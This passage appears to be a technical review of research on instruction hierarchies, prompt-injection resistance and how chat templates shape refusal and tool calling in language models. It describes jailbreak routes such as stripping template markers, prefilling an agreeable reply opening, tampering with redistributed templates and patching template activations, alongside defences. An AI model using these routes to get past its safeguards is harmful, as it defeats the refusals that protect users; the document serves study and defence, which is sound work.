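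Chen and colleagues measure success as performance under conflict divided by performance on the same task without conflict. A model that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent under conflict would score 75 percent. Training raised the average score by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B on benchmarks with other kinds of conflict, including injections in tool results. Training on part of HieraSuite plus the new examples gave scores 18.0 and 10.5 points higher than training on that part alone. Average performance on tasks without conflict rose 1.7 points for Qwen and fell 1.1 for Gemma. Some scores exceeded 100 percent, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as over-defence and suggest mixing in examples without conflicts.

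The training data places each text-processing instruction in both the system and user roles, so the model cannot learn to associate certain tasks with the system role. But the system message still comes first, so a model that learned to apply the first instruction to the second message would fit the data as well as one that learned to obey the system label.

### Task and position as shortcuts

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that models do learn such substitutes for role labels. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 was given a system message with instructions to decline certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. A sentence telling the model to ignore this limit was then added to either the user message or the end of the system message. The original model refused 100 percent of the time when the sentence was in the user message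 and 74 percent when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, the rates were 99.8 and 99.2 percent. The training had made the model more resistant to the sentence, but which message contained it now made almost no difference.

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues left attacks out of the training data so that a model could not succeed by memorizing them. They used about 2,300 benign examples with 50 system tasks, and each user message could be read either as data for the task or as a separate request. For example, if the system task is to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the right response is "Hypothetical". They then tested the models on attacks against a simulated password system.

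Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B resisted many of the attacks, but it still obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, a task similar to those in the training set's system messages. Wang and colleagues therefore exchanged the system and user texts in their validation examples. A model that follows roles should now carry out the other instruction, but the outputs stayed largely the same. The model had learned which tasks to obey. Adding exchanged examples to the training data removed much of this shortcut:

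| Share of attacks resisted | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| After the original training set | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| With exchanged examples added | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The improved model depended on the position of the main task. When Wang and colleagues inserted harmless general instructions before the main task in the system message, accuracy on one test fell from 100 percent to below 50. Accuracy fell much less when the same sentences came after the main task. Inserted sentences add meaning as well as distance, so the researchers also tried filler tokens with no content, and then changed only the position numbers, not the text. In both cases the model gradually stopped treating the main task as an instruction as its distance from the start grew. This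 resembles the finding by Ye and colleagues that a role probe rates early text as system-like whatever its label.

### A gap in the position numbers

A transformer receives a number for each token's position in the sequence. Wang and colleagues used these numbers to separate the roles. If the last system token is at position *k*, the first user token is normally at *k* + 1. They moved it to *k* + 1 + *d* and kept the order within each message. With *d* = 512 and a system message ending at position 8, the user message starts at 521. The text does not change, but the user tokens are now further from the system tokens, and fine-tuning can teach the model to use that distance.

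On the original training set, without exchanged examples, the gap improved most results:

| Attack set | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

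The gap also reduced the damage from inserted text. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell only slightly, from 98 percent to 97 or 96 depending on *d*, and Gemma's stayed at 100. Training the boundary tokens themselves had little effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes models very good at marking the first tokens of a text but gives them little practice with chat delimiters. Their experiments used only two roles and models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, so they do not show how the method would work in a long conversation with several tool results.

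### Marking every token

A role label normally appears once, at the start of a message, and the network has to carry that information to the words that follow. Segment embeddings supply it at every word. A model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second, learned vector for the token's level in the hierarchy:

input vector = token embedding + role embedding.

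If the word "send" has the embedding (3, 1, 0, 2) and the role vector for tool text is (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0), the network receives their sum, (3.5, 1, −0.5, 2). These vectors are invented, and real ones have thousands of entries. The model learns the role vectors during instruction tuning. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role vectors with new delimiter tokens and preference training on all ten pairings of five instruction levels. Its training data include 2,000 benign examples to limit unnecessary refusals.

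Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leave instruction tokens unchanged. The operation takes the entries in pairs:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation turns the same invented vector, (3, 1, 0, 2), into (−1, 3, −2, 0), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. The surrounding software determines which text counts as data. An email program, for example, would rotate the vectors for the contents of every email but not those for the user's request.

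Zverev and colleagues measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives this gain for five of the six models. It also gives their ordinary performance, measured by how often the model carries out instructions in the same dataset and how often a GPT-4 judge prefers its answers to those of an older GPT-3.5 model.

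| Model | Gain in separation | Instructions carried out, ordinary | With ASIDE | Answers preferred, ordinary | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.3 | 38.8% | 39.1% | 80.3% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.6 | 60.3% | 61.9% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 71.7% | 72.6% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.1 | 58.9% | 66.3% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.1 | 45.0% | 25.3% | 44.3% | 45.4% |

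The sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 70.3 to 63.0 percent on the first measure and from 89.3 to 86.6 on the second. Zverev and colleagues say that ASIDE matches ordinary models in utility, and they attribute Mistral's result to a brittle test because Mistral's answers did not get worse on the other measure. They may be right, but the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, is hard to take at face value because it came with the largest loss in instruction following.

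ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of prompt injections, from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark of text tasks and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another benchmark, even though the training data contained no attacks. Segment embeddings gave almost no improvement on the same tests. An analysis of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that ASIDE is more resistant because it keeps instructions and data easier to tell apart in later layers. A probe could distinguish them perfectly at the first layer with either design. In later layers, the probe's accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the level of an ordinary model, but it remained higher with ASIDE. When the researchers gave injected instructions the unrotated embeddings, the model carried them out almost twice as often, so the rotation itself contributes to the resistance.

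All these are research models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned from pretrained versions on 51,800 ordinary examples. The tests cover single exchanges with two kinds of text. A ranking with four or five levels would need more transformations, which they leave to future work.

### The same instruction in another role

The standard role labels can have only a weak effect on released models. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as all capitals and all lower case. They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them. They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models satisfied a single constraint 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time, but when the constraints conflicted, they followed the one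 in the system message in only 9.6 to 45.8 percent of responses on average.

The exchange matters because a model can seem to obey the system message by accident. A model that always writes in lower case will obey the system message whenever it asks for lower case and never when it asks for the opposite. It therefore averages 50 percent without using the role labels at all. With both constraints in the user message, all six models preferred lower case, and they also preferred writing more than ten sentences to writing fewer than five. *IHEval* (2025), which compares aligned and conflicting inputs on nine tasks, also concludes that mainstream models struggle to recognise which instruction has priority.

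When Geng and colleagues numbered the constraints in the text and added a sentence saying which one took priority, Llama-3.1-70B followed the right constraint 75.8 percent of the time, up from 14.2, and GPT-4o 71.4 percent, up from 47.0. The sentence worked at least as well in the user message as in the system message. This suggests that the models could prioritise instructions but did not use the role label to do so.

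In these tests, the system constraint always came first and the user's constraint was next to the task, so position could explain part of the failure. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects of position and role in *Position, Role or Label?*. They put the same policy either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message as labelled text, and varied its position independently. They tested 14 open-weight models in 26 configurations, running the Qwen models with thinking on and off.

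In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models were less likely to follow an initial policy over conflicting later messages when the policy was sent in its real role than when it was sent as labelled user text. The gap was 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations. In every Qwen configuration, the model did not follow a policy at the start of the system message in most conflicts with later messages. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed the policy in most cases where they acted. Training can evidently give the role some authority, but even gpt-oss was more likely to follow the policy in these tasks when it came from a labelled user message.

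The effect of an instruction's position also depends on the model and on how the software divides the messages. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the first one 72 to 95 percent of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the first one 23 to 63 percent of the time, and Qwen 3 usually followed the later one. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama favoured the beginning of the text.

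### Adaptive attacks

Tests on fixed collections of attacks tend to overstate robustness, because a real attacker can change approach after a failure. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack their models and revise their attempts, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7 percent against the retrained version, despite making more attempts per task against the latter (52 versus 33). Adding a second model to check responses before release lowered the figure to 7.1 percent. The tasks were of the same types as those in the training set, which probably favoured the retrained model. When the researchers trained an attacker model against the retrained model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, though more slowly with the output check in place.

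Chen and colleagues did not test their models against attacks adapted to them, and Wang and Zverev used fixed attack sets. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that deployed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still often mistake tool text for a user message when both its content and its apparent structure are misleading. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, it remained vulnerable to misleading structure. They point out that the published tests of segment embeddings and position gaps did not include imitations of a template's special markers. Zverev and colleagues did test an attack that imitated the plain-text format of their prompts, and only ASIDE, one of their three designs, resisted it with any consistency.

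## Refusal when the chat template is altered or missing

A ranking of roles gives a model a reason to treat the same instruction differently under different labels, but a harmful request is harmful whatever markers surround it. In many models, refusal still depends on the template. Removing part of the template can raise the share of harmful requests a model carries out by more than 30 percentage points, and later training on harmless examples can weaken refusal more in one format than in another.

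### Distillation on harmless data

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token, often together with a reference answer. Developers use it to obtain models that are cheap to run.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. The students could already refuse harmful requests. The training data were 11,435 harmless instructions with answers, such as asking which percussion instruments are easy to learn. One version of each student was trained on the data in its own chat template, and another was trained on the data in a plain format, with ordinary text headings introducing the instruction and the response.

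The training loss gives equal weight to the reference answer and to the teacher:

L = 0.5 · (−ln q(reference token)) + 0.5 · Σ p ln(p / q)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the first word of an answer are 0.80 for "Try", 0.19 for "Drums" and 0.01 for "Sorry", and the student's are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the reference answer starts with "Try", the loss is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.12, or about 0.32. Training lowers the student's score for a token in proportion to how far the student's probability exceeds the target. For "Sorry", the student's probability is 0.10 above the reference target and 0.09 above the teacher's, so both parts of the loss make an apology less likely.

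Training on a harmless question about drums should make an apology less likely for that question, but it may also make apologies less likely after the markers that open the assistant's turn, whatever the request. This is because the template helps produce the activations where the update takes place, and the data contain no harmful requests to counteract it. Budathoki and colleagues also suspect that training on harmless answers in the chat template weakens a learned link between its markers and refusal.

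They then tested all the students in the standard chat template on SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and on 1,600 prompts they generated from 320 harmful behaviours in HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with, according to an automated judge, and a score for ordinary answers based on word overlap with reference answers.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled in plain format | Distilled in chat template |
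|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 27.36 | 30.86 |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.18 | 29.81 | 39.75 |
| Llama | Ordinary answers | 19.84 | 24.75 | 29.03 |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 19.18 | 51.36 |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.56 | 14.25 | 19.56 |
| Gemma | Ordinary answers | 22.35 | 23.63 | 30.18 |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 34.93 | 40.99 |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.69 | 17.81 | 30.81 |
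| Qwen | Ordinary answers | 22.46 | 23.96 | 28.95 |

Distillation in the chat template led to more harmful compliance than distillation in the plain format in all six comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning of a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, on the same data had a similar effect. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 12 to 46 percent in the chat template, but only to 13 percent in the plain format.

The students distilled in the plain format also improved less on ordinary answers, so they might be safer only because they learned less. Training on mixed data suggests that this doesn't fully explain the difference. With half the examples in each format, Llama and Gemma gained about 90 percent of the extra answer quality that the chat template brings, but Llama gained only 23 percent of the extra compliance on SORRY-Bench and Gemma 61 percent.

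### Removing parts of the template

If the loss of refusal depended on particular markers, removing them at test time should make the distilled student behave more like the original. Budathoki and colleagues repeated HarmBench without the tokens that mark turn and sequence boundaries, without the user and assistant tags, in the plain format, and with only the request. The last row for each family gives the rate for the student distilled in the chat template minus the rate for the original student.

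| Student | Standard template | No boundary tokens | No role tags | Plain format | Bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 12.18 | 16.38 | 22.31 | 35.44 | 35.69 |
| Llama, plain distillation | 29.81 | 17.50 | 22.50 | 33.31 | 28.19 |
| Llama, chat distillation | 39.75 | 25.75 | 24.75 | 42.56 | 39.81 |
| *Llama, difference* | +27.57 | +9.37 | +2.44 | +7.12 | +4.12 |
| Gemma, original | 11.56 | 15.69 | 17.81 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
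| Gemma, plain distillation | 14.25 | 19.00 | 22.94 | 34.81 | 16.06 |
| Gemma, chat distillation | 19.56 | 23.38 | 26.00 | 27.56 | 17.00 |
| *Gemma, difference* | +8.00 | +7.69 | +8.19 | +9.81 | +2.50 |
| Qwen, original | 17.69 | 32.44 | 48.75 | 33.94 | 32.13 |
| Qwen, plain distillation | 17.81 | 36.19 | 44.50 | 38.44 | 31.94 |
| Qwen, chat distillation | 30.81 | 38.44 | 45.75 | 38.56 | 32.75 |
| *Qwen, difference* | +13.12 | +6.00 | −3.00 | +4.62 | +0.62 |

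Budathoki and colleagues conclude that no single component accounts for the loss in all three families. The Gemma results support them, since the difference stays near 8 points whether they remove the boundary tokens or the role tags. In Llama and Qwen, however, the difference nearly disappears or reverses without role tags, which makes the tags look like the main cause there. (With 1,600 prompts, chance alone can produce differences of 2 or 3 points.)

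But a difference can shrink because the distilled model recovers or because the original gets worse. In Qwen, removing the role tags raised compliance by 15 points in the distilled student and by 31 in the original, so the difference shrank only because the original lost more refusals than the student did. In Llama, compliance fell by 15 points in the distilled student and rose by 10 in the original, which is better evidence that part of the student's loss of refusals depended on the role tags.

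Even this evidence depends on the 39.75 percent for Llama in the standard template, which is well above the 26.4 and 26.6 percent obtained with two other distillation losses. The 29.81 percent after plain-format distillation is also well above the 12.5 and 12.6 percent from those losses. If about 26 percent is more typical for chat distillation, removing the role tags hardly restored refusal in Llama either. The conclusion that no single component is responsible therefore still holds, but the ablations are too irregular to show how much each contributes.

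The pattern is clearer when the test format matches the plain training format. The table shows the change in compliance on SORRY-Bench, in percentage points, relative to the original student in the same test format.

| Student | Chat distillation, chat test | Plain distillation, chat test | Chat distillation, plain test | Plain distillation, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +4.14 | +0.64 | +19.24 | +15.46 |
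| Gemma | +35.32 | +3.14 | +51.59 | +21.07 |
| Qwen | +4.70 | −1.36 | +9.17 | +12.73 |

Distillation in the plain format appears nearly harmless when the model is tested with the chat template, but it raises compliance by 13 to 21 points when the model is tested in the plain format. On HarmBench, the same contrast is strong in Gemma, weak in Qwen and absent in Llama. Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in a plain format and deploying with the chat template. This could suit a company that controls the template, but it would protect downloadable models less, because people can run them in any format.

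### The teacher's format and the refusal direction

The student and the teacher can also use different formats during distillation. These are the compliance rates in the standard chat template for the four combinations:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.81 | 19.18 |
| Plain | Chat | 11.44 | 16.90 |
| Chat | Plain | 13.44 | 18.33 |
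| Chat | Chat | 39.75 | 51.36 |

Budathoki and colleagues regard the student's format as the main cause, but the two mixed combinations differ by only about 2 points, and large losses in Gemma appear only when both models use the chat template. The teacher can't be essential, though, because fine-tuning Gemma in the chat template without a teacher gave 53.18 percent. A teacher in another format may have held back the student's learning in general. Scores for ordinary answers would help settle this, but the study has none for the mixed combinations.

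The researchers also computed a refusal direction for each student at test time, in the chat template. After distillation in the plain format, its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. After distillation in the chat template, the similarity was 0.75 in Llama, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.53 in Gemma. In Gemma, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction also fell by half.

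Part of this rotation may have little to do with refusal. The harmless prompts came from the distillation dataset, so training on them could have moved their activations. Removing the rotated direction from the students distilled in the chat template suggests that two of them still used it. On 40 harmful requests, compliance rose from 25 to 62.5 percent in Gemma and from 20 to 55 percent in Qwen. It fell in Llama, but 9 of the 40 outputs had become repetitive or off-topic. Budathoki and colleagues added the original direction only to the students distilled in the plain format, whose compliance fell to between 0 and 5 percent. Adding it to the damaged students would have tested whether the rotation caused their loss of refusal.

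### The first few tokens of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) attributes the fragility of refusal to how little alignment changes beyond the start of an answer. The token probabilities of aligned models differed from those of their pretrained versions mainly over the first few tokens. Refusal training had made the models likely to open with an apology, and an answer that opens this way usually continues as a refusal. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned models behaved much like the pretrained ones.

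Suppose an aligned model starts a harmful answer 1 percent of the time and finishes 90 percent of the harmful answers it starts. It then produces a complete harmful answer 0.9 percent of the time. If the prompt already contains the opening, that rises to 90 percent. The test results in *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) are consistent with this. Llama-3-8B gave no harmful replies to direct requests, but 84 percent of its replies were harmful when the assistant's turn already contained a short agreeable opening.

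Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and limiting how far later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of an answer's first tokens. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to abandon an unsafe answer and begin again. Limiting changes to the first tokens' probabilities would directly address the mechanism in the drum example, but the 2026 distillation study did not include such a limit.

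### The tokens just before the answer

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety decisions rely too heavily on the template tokens between the request and the answer. These tokens are identical in every conversation, but their activations vary because the model can draw on the request when it processes them. Template tokens before the request cannot hold information about it because these models attend only to earlier positions.

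The researchers studied six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful and harmless requests of equal token length and measured attention from the last template token, where the model predicts the start of its answer. Attention weights show how much each earlier position contributes. In Llama-3-8B, the average weight on the template tokens was 0.045 higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and the weight on the request was 0.050 lower. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the request was 0.178 lower, but the weight on the template was only 0.025 higher. Most of the remaining weight went to the first token of the sequence, which often receives attention when a head retrieves nothing. The attention results therefore support the account much better in Llama-3-8B than in Llama-2-7B.

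Leong and colleagues then intervened on the vectors that attention passes forward. They replaced the vectors from one region, either the request or the template, with those from a harmless prompt and left the other region unchanged. A probe at the last position, 98.7 percent accurate on average, measured how far the model had moved towards compliance:

effect = (patched − harmful) / (harmless − harmful)

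Suppose the probe reads −4 for a harmful request and 6 for a harmless one. If patching the template tokens raises the harmful reading to 3, it covers 7 of the 10 points between them, an effect of 0.7. If patching the request raises it only to −3, the effect is 0.1. These readings are invented, but the published curves show the same pattern. Patching a few important attention heads at the template tokens moved the probe substantially, while patching the request did little. In most models, the gap stayed large as the number of patched heads grew.

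Patching the request did not change the template activations, which the harmful request had already shaped. The result therefore means only that the last token gets its information about harm mostly through the template, not that the words of the request are unimportant.

When the researchers kept the template patch in place throughout the answer, without changing the text of the request, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as they did under three established attacks, or more often. One reply announced a simple maths problem before complying, so the patch had also carried over some content from the harmless prompt. The template activations evidently summarise more about the request than whether it is harmful.

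### Predictions for a changed template

The two accounts are compatible. A model could gather evidence of harm at the template tokens and express its decision in the first tokens of the answer. Both also help explain the distillation results, because training in the chat template alters the model's behaviour at exactly these positions. They still lead to different expectations when the format changes:

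| Change | If refusal is concentrated in the first answer tokens | If the decision relies on the template tokens | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the answer supplied | Refusal largely fails | Evidence of harm remains available, so refusal may survive | Llama-3-8B: 0 to 84% |
| Template from another developer | Refusal survives if the model still starts an assistant's answer | Refusal survives if the new tokens can gather the same evidence | Llama-3-8B: 0 to 0.2 or 1.5% |
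| Template removed | Refusal weakens if the model continues the text instead of answering | Refusal weakens unless other tokens take over | Llama-3-8B: 0 to 50%; Llama-3.2-3B: 12 to 36%; Gemma-2-2B: 12 to 15% |

The first change favours the account based on answer tokens, because evidence of harm at the template tokens was apparently not enough to stop Llama-3-8B once an answer had begun. The same model still refused under two unfamiliar templates, so its refusal cannot depend on the exact markers from training.

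Leong and colleagues included Gemma-2-2B among the models whose decisions pass mainly through the template, yet it refused almost as often without one. In a small experiment on the same model, when a request ended with a quotation mark, the activations at that mark had large effects on refusal in the middle layers, much like those at the template tokens. Ordinary punctuation might therefore take over the role of the template tokens when they are missing. Patching the final tokens of bare requests would test this. Alternatively, Gemma may sometimes have continued a bare request instead of answering it, which the judge would not have counted as compliance.

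Neither account predicts the results for the original Qwen student, which complied with more HarmBench requests when only the role tags were removed (49 percent) than when the whole template was missing (32 percent).

### Users and files that change the template

Developers train models to follow a template, but users can depart from it, and a model that learned to refuse in one format may not refuse in another. Jiang and colleagues omitted or replaced the template's markers, or wrote part of the assistant's turn. For each of eight models from 2023 and 2024, at least one of these changes made harmful replies much more likely.

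Someone who redistributes a model could also alter its template before it reaches the user. The template is usually a short program that comes with the model's weights, and an altered version could add or remove text in every conversation. A check of the weights alone would not detect the change, because the weights would remain identical.

### Keeping user text separate from the markers

One defence operates in the tokenizer, the program that converts text into token numbers. If software joins the template and the user's message into one string before tokenizing it, characters in the message that spell a marker can become the marker itself. Suppose token 900 ends a turn, and the ordinary tokens 12, 345 and 13 spell the same characters. A safer program tokenizes the message separately without recognizing markers, which produces 12, 345 and 13, and then adds the real token 900 after the message.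 The user can still write about the marker but cannot end the turn by typing it.

The rule must cover every token with a structural function, including tool-call tags that are not flagged as special. Tool results and retrieved documents need the same treatment as user messages. Escaping does not affect text that imitates a role's style or uses ordinary characters to mimic a template.

A company that serves a model over the internet can go further by accepting only a list of messages and applying the template on its own servers. Jiang and colleagues could not test altered markers on Gemini or Claude because the interfaces did not let them change the markers. They could still supply the beginning of a reply, and this made harmful replies much more frequent in these models too. An interface therefore has to stop users from writing part of the assistant's turn as well as from altering the markers.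 People who run an open model on their own computers can bypass these protections.

### Checking where a template came from

A user can detect an altered template by comparing it with the copy the original developer published. Comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files' exact contents, makes this quick. A mismatch is a reason to read the differences, but it does not prove tampering, since redistributors also fix errors and adapt templates to other software. Templates are short enough for a person to read, unlike a model's billions of weights.

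Software can also render a set of standard conversations and compare the resulting tokens with the expected ones. The set should include conversations with and without a system message, with tools, and with several turns, because templates handle these cases differently. These tests can miss a change that takes effect only when a particular word appears. Running the template in a restricted environment stops it from reading files or starting other programs, but not from inserting text into the conversation.

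### Training on varied formats

Escaping and file checks keep the format intact, while training can make refusal depend less on it. Jiang and colleagues tested such training on Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, by adding examples with altered templates and supplied reply openings to its training data. They compared this training with a safety reminder in the system message and with SafeDecoding, which lowers the probability of unsafe tokens during generation. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies under each change and the score on MT-Bench, which rates ordinary conversation out of 10.

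| Defence | Markers removed | Another template | Generic opening supplied | Tailored opening supplied | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 37.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 6.28 |
| Safety reminder | 16.3 | 2.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0 | 3.3 | 90.0 | 83.7 | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 2.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.02 |

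Twenty passes of adversarial training through the data nearly removed the weakness but lowered conversation quality by 0.26 points. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant loss, because it took Vicuna from about the level of Llama-2-70B-chat to below Llama-2-7B-chat. The reminder lowered quality almost as much and SafeDecoding lowered it more, though both left most of the weakness in place. On these figures, adversarial training offered the best trade-off of the three.

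The near-zero rates probably overstate how well the training generalizes. The researchers split one augmented dataset, 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing, so the model was tested on the same kinds of alteration it was trained on. A better test would keep entire formats out of the training data. It would also include harmless requests in altered formats, to check that the model had not learned to refuse whenever the template is unusual.

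### Detecting harm during the answer

A further defence is to keep checking for harm after the answer has begun. Leong and colleagues took a harmfulness direction *d* from a template position in a middle layer and applied it to each activation *x* of the answer. If the reading exceeded a threshold λ, they strengthened the signal:

if x · d > λ, replace x with x + αd

The method needs no retraining. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack from 89, 62 and 94 percent to 0, 6 and 12 percent. In Llama-3-8B, one attack had never worked, and the success rates of the other two fell from 30 and 57 percent to 3 and 16 percent. Leong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, since the model keeps the shortcut it learned. They did not measure how often it interrupts harmless answers, so its effect on helpfulness is unknown.

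A separate classifier that screens finished answers can work even when the template has failed completely, because it judges the text rather than the model's activations. Jiang and colleagues expect such classifiers to be effective but note that added delay and false alarms discourage companies from using them.

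## What makes Qwen3 call a tool instead of answering

When a template lists tools, the model can either answer in text or open a tool call. Gong and colleagues traced this choice in Qwen3-8B to the instructions for writing a call, the verb in the user's request, and one direction in the model's activations.

The researchers ran the model with thinking switched off, so that its first token was either the opening tool-call tag or the first word of an answer. They counted a call whenever the tag was the most probable first token. With thinking on, the model would reason first and could decide whether to call a tool at any point in that reasoning. Because the measure covers only the first token, a reply that started with a sentence of text and then called a tool would count as no call.

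### Prompts that differ in one verb

Each prompt in the main experiment contained a programming task and offered one tool, `write_file`. In one pair of prompts, the user asked the model to save the body of a function in `solve.py`, and the model opened a tool call. The other prompt differed only in its first word, which was "Explore" instead of "Save", and the model answered in text.

Gong and colleagues built 500 such pairs from four collections of programming problems in Python, Java and C++, using 300 to develop the analysis and 200 to test it. The execution verbs were add, build, complete, save and write, and the analysis verbs were discuss, explore, inspect, review and study. The researchers kept only pairs in which the execution verb led to a tool call and the analysis verb did not. This selection created the clean split between the two groups, so effects measured on these pairs may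 be clearer than on ordinary requests.

The two classes of verb also depend on the tool. With 100 requests per combination, the model called the tool at these rates:

| Verb | Tool: `write_file` | Tool: `submit_review` |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 100% | 34% |
| Review | 4% | 100% |

The verb "review" makes Qwen3 less likely to call a tool only when the available tool has nothing to do with reviewing. Its effect therefore depends on whether it fits the tool's schema, not simply on whether the model treats it as a verb that needs a tool.

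### Which part of the scaffold creates the tendency to call

Gong and colleagues divided the scaffold into role instructions, the tool schema and a format template, which explains how to write a call and contains the opening tag itself. They removed parts of the scaffold on 200 tasks and measured the average probability that the first token was the opening tag. The neutral requests used the verbs "consider", "handle", "take", "use" and "process".

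| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, schema, format template | 0.85 | 0.004 | 0.845 |
| Role instructions, schema | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.541 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Role instructions, filler as long as the schema, format template | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.576 |

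The format template makes Qwen3 tend to call a tool. When the system turn contains only the template and lists no tools, the model still opens a call almost every time, even when the user asks it to discuss something. Without the template, the probability that it opens a call on a neutral request drops below one in a million.

That drop shows that the format template makes the model produce the tag, but whether the template also makes the model more inclined to act is less certain. The template is the only part of the prompt that shows the tag, and the experiment measures only the tag. Without the template, a model might still try to act, for instance by writing a function call as ordinary text, and the experiment would not count that attempt.

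Gong and colleagues conclude that the schema makes Qwen3's tendency to call a tool sensitive to the request. The full scaffold does separate analysis requests from neutral ones far better than the version without a schema. Length explains part of the change. Filler in place of the schema lowers the probability of a tool call on analysis requests from 0.41 to 0.16, but it also lowers the probability on neutral requests, so the difference hardly grows. The real schema lowers the probability on analysis requests to 0.004 without lowering it much on neutral ones.

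The conclusion leaves out the separate effect of the role instructions. Adding them to the format template raises the difference from 0.005 to 0.541, a larger increase than the schema then adds. Gong and colleagues do not report results for the schema and format template without role instructions, so we don't know how much the schema would add without them.

### The tool-call vector

To find where the verb affects the decision, Gong and colleagues patched activations from each execution prompt into the run of the paired analysis prompt, one layer and position at a time. Patching changed the decision at the verb in early layers and at the final position of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching the final position made the model call a tool on all 200 held-out analysis prompts.

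To separate what the pairs have in common from the details of each task, the researchers took the mean difference over the 300 training pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σᵢ [h(execution promptᵢ) − h(analysis promptᵢ)]

Adding the tool-call vector μ to the activation at the same layer and position turned every answer into a call on held-out analysis prompts, and subtracting it turned every call into an answer on execution prompts.

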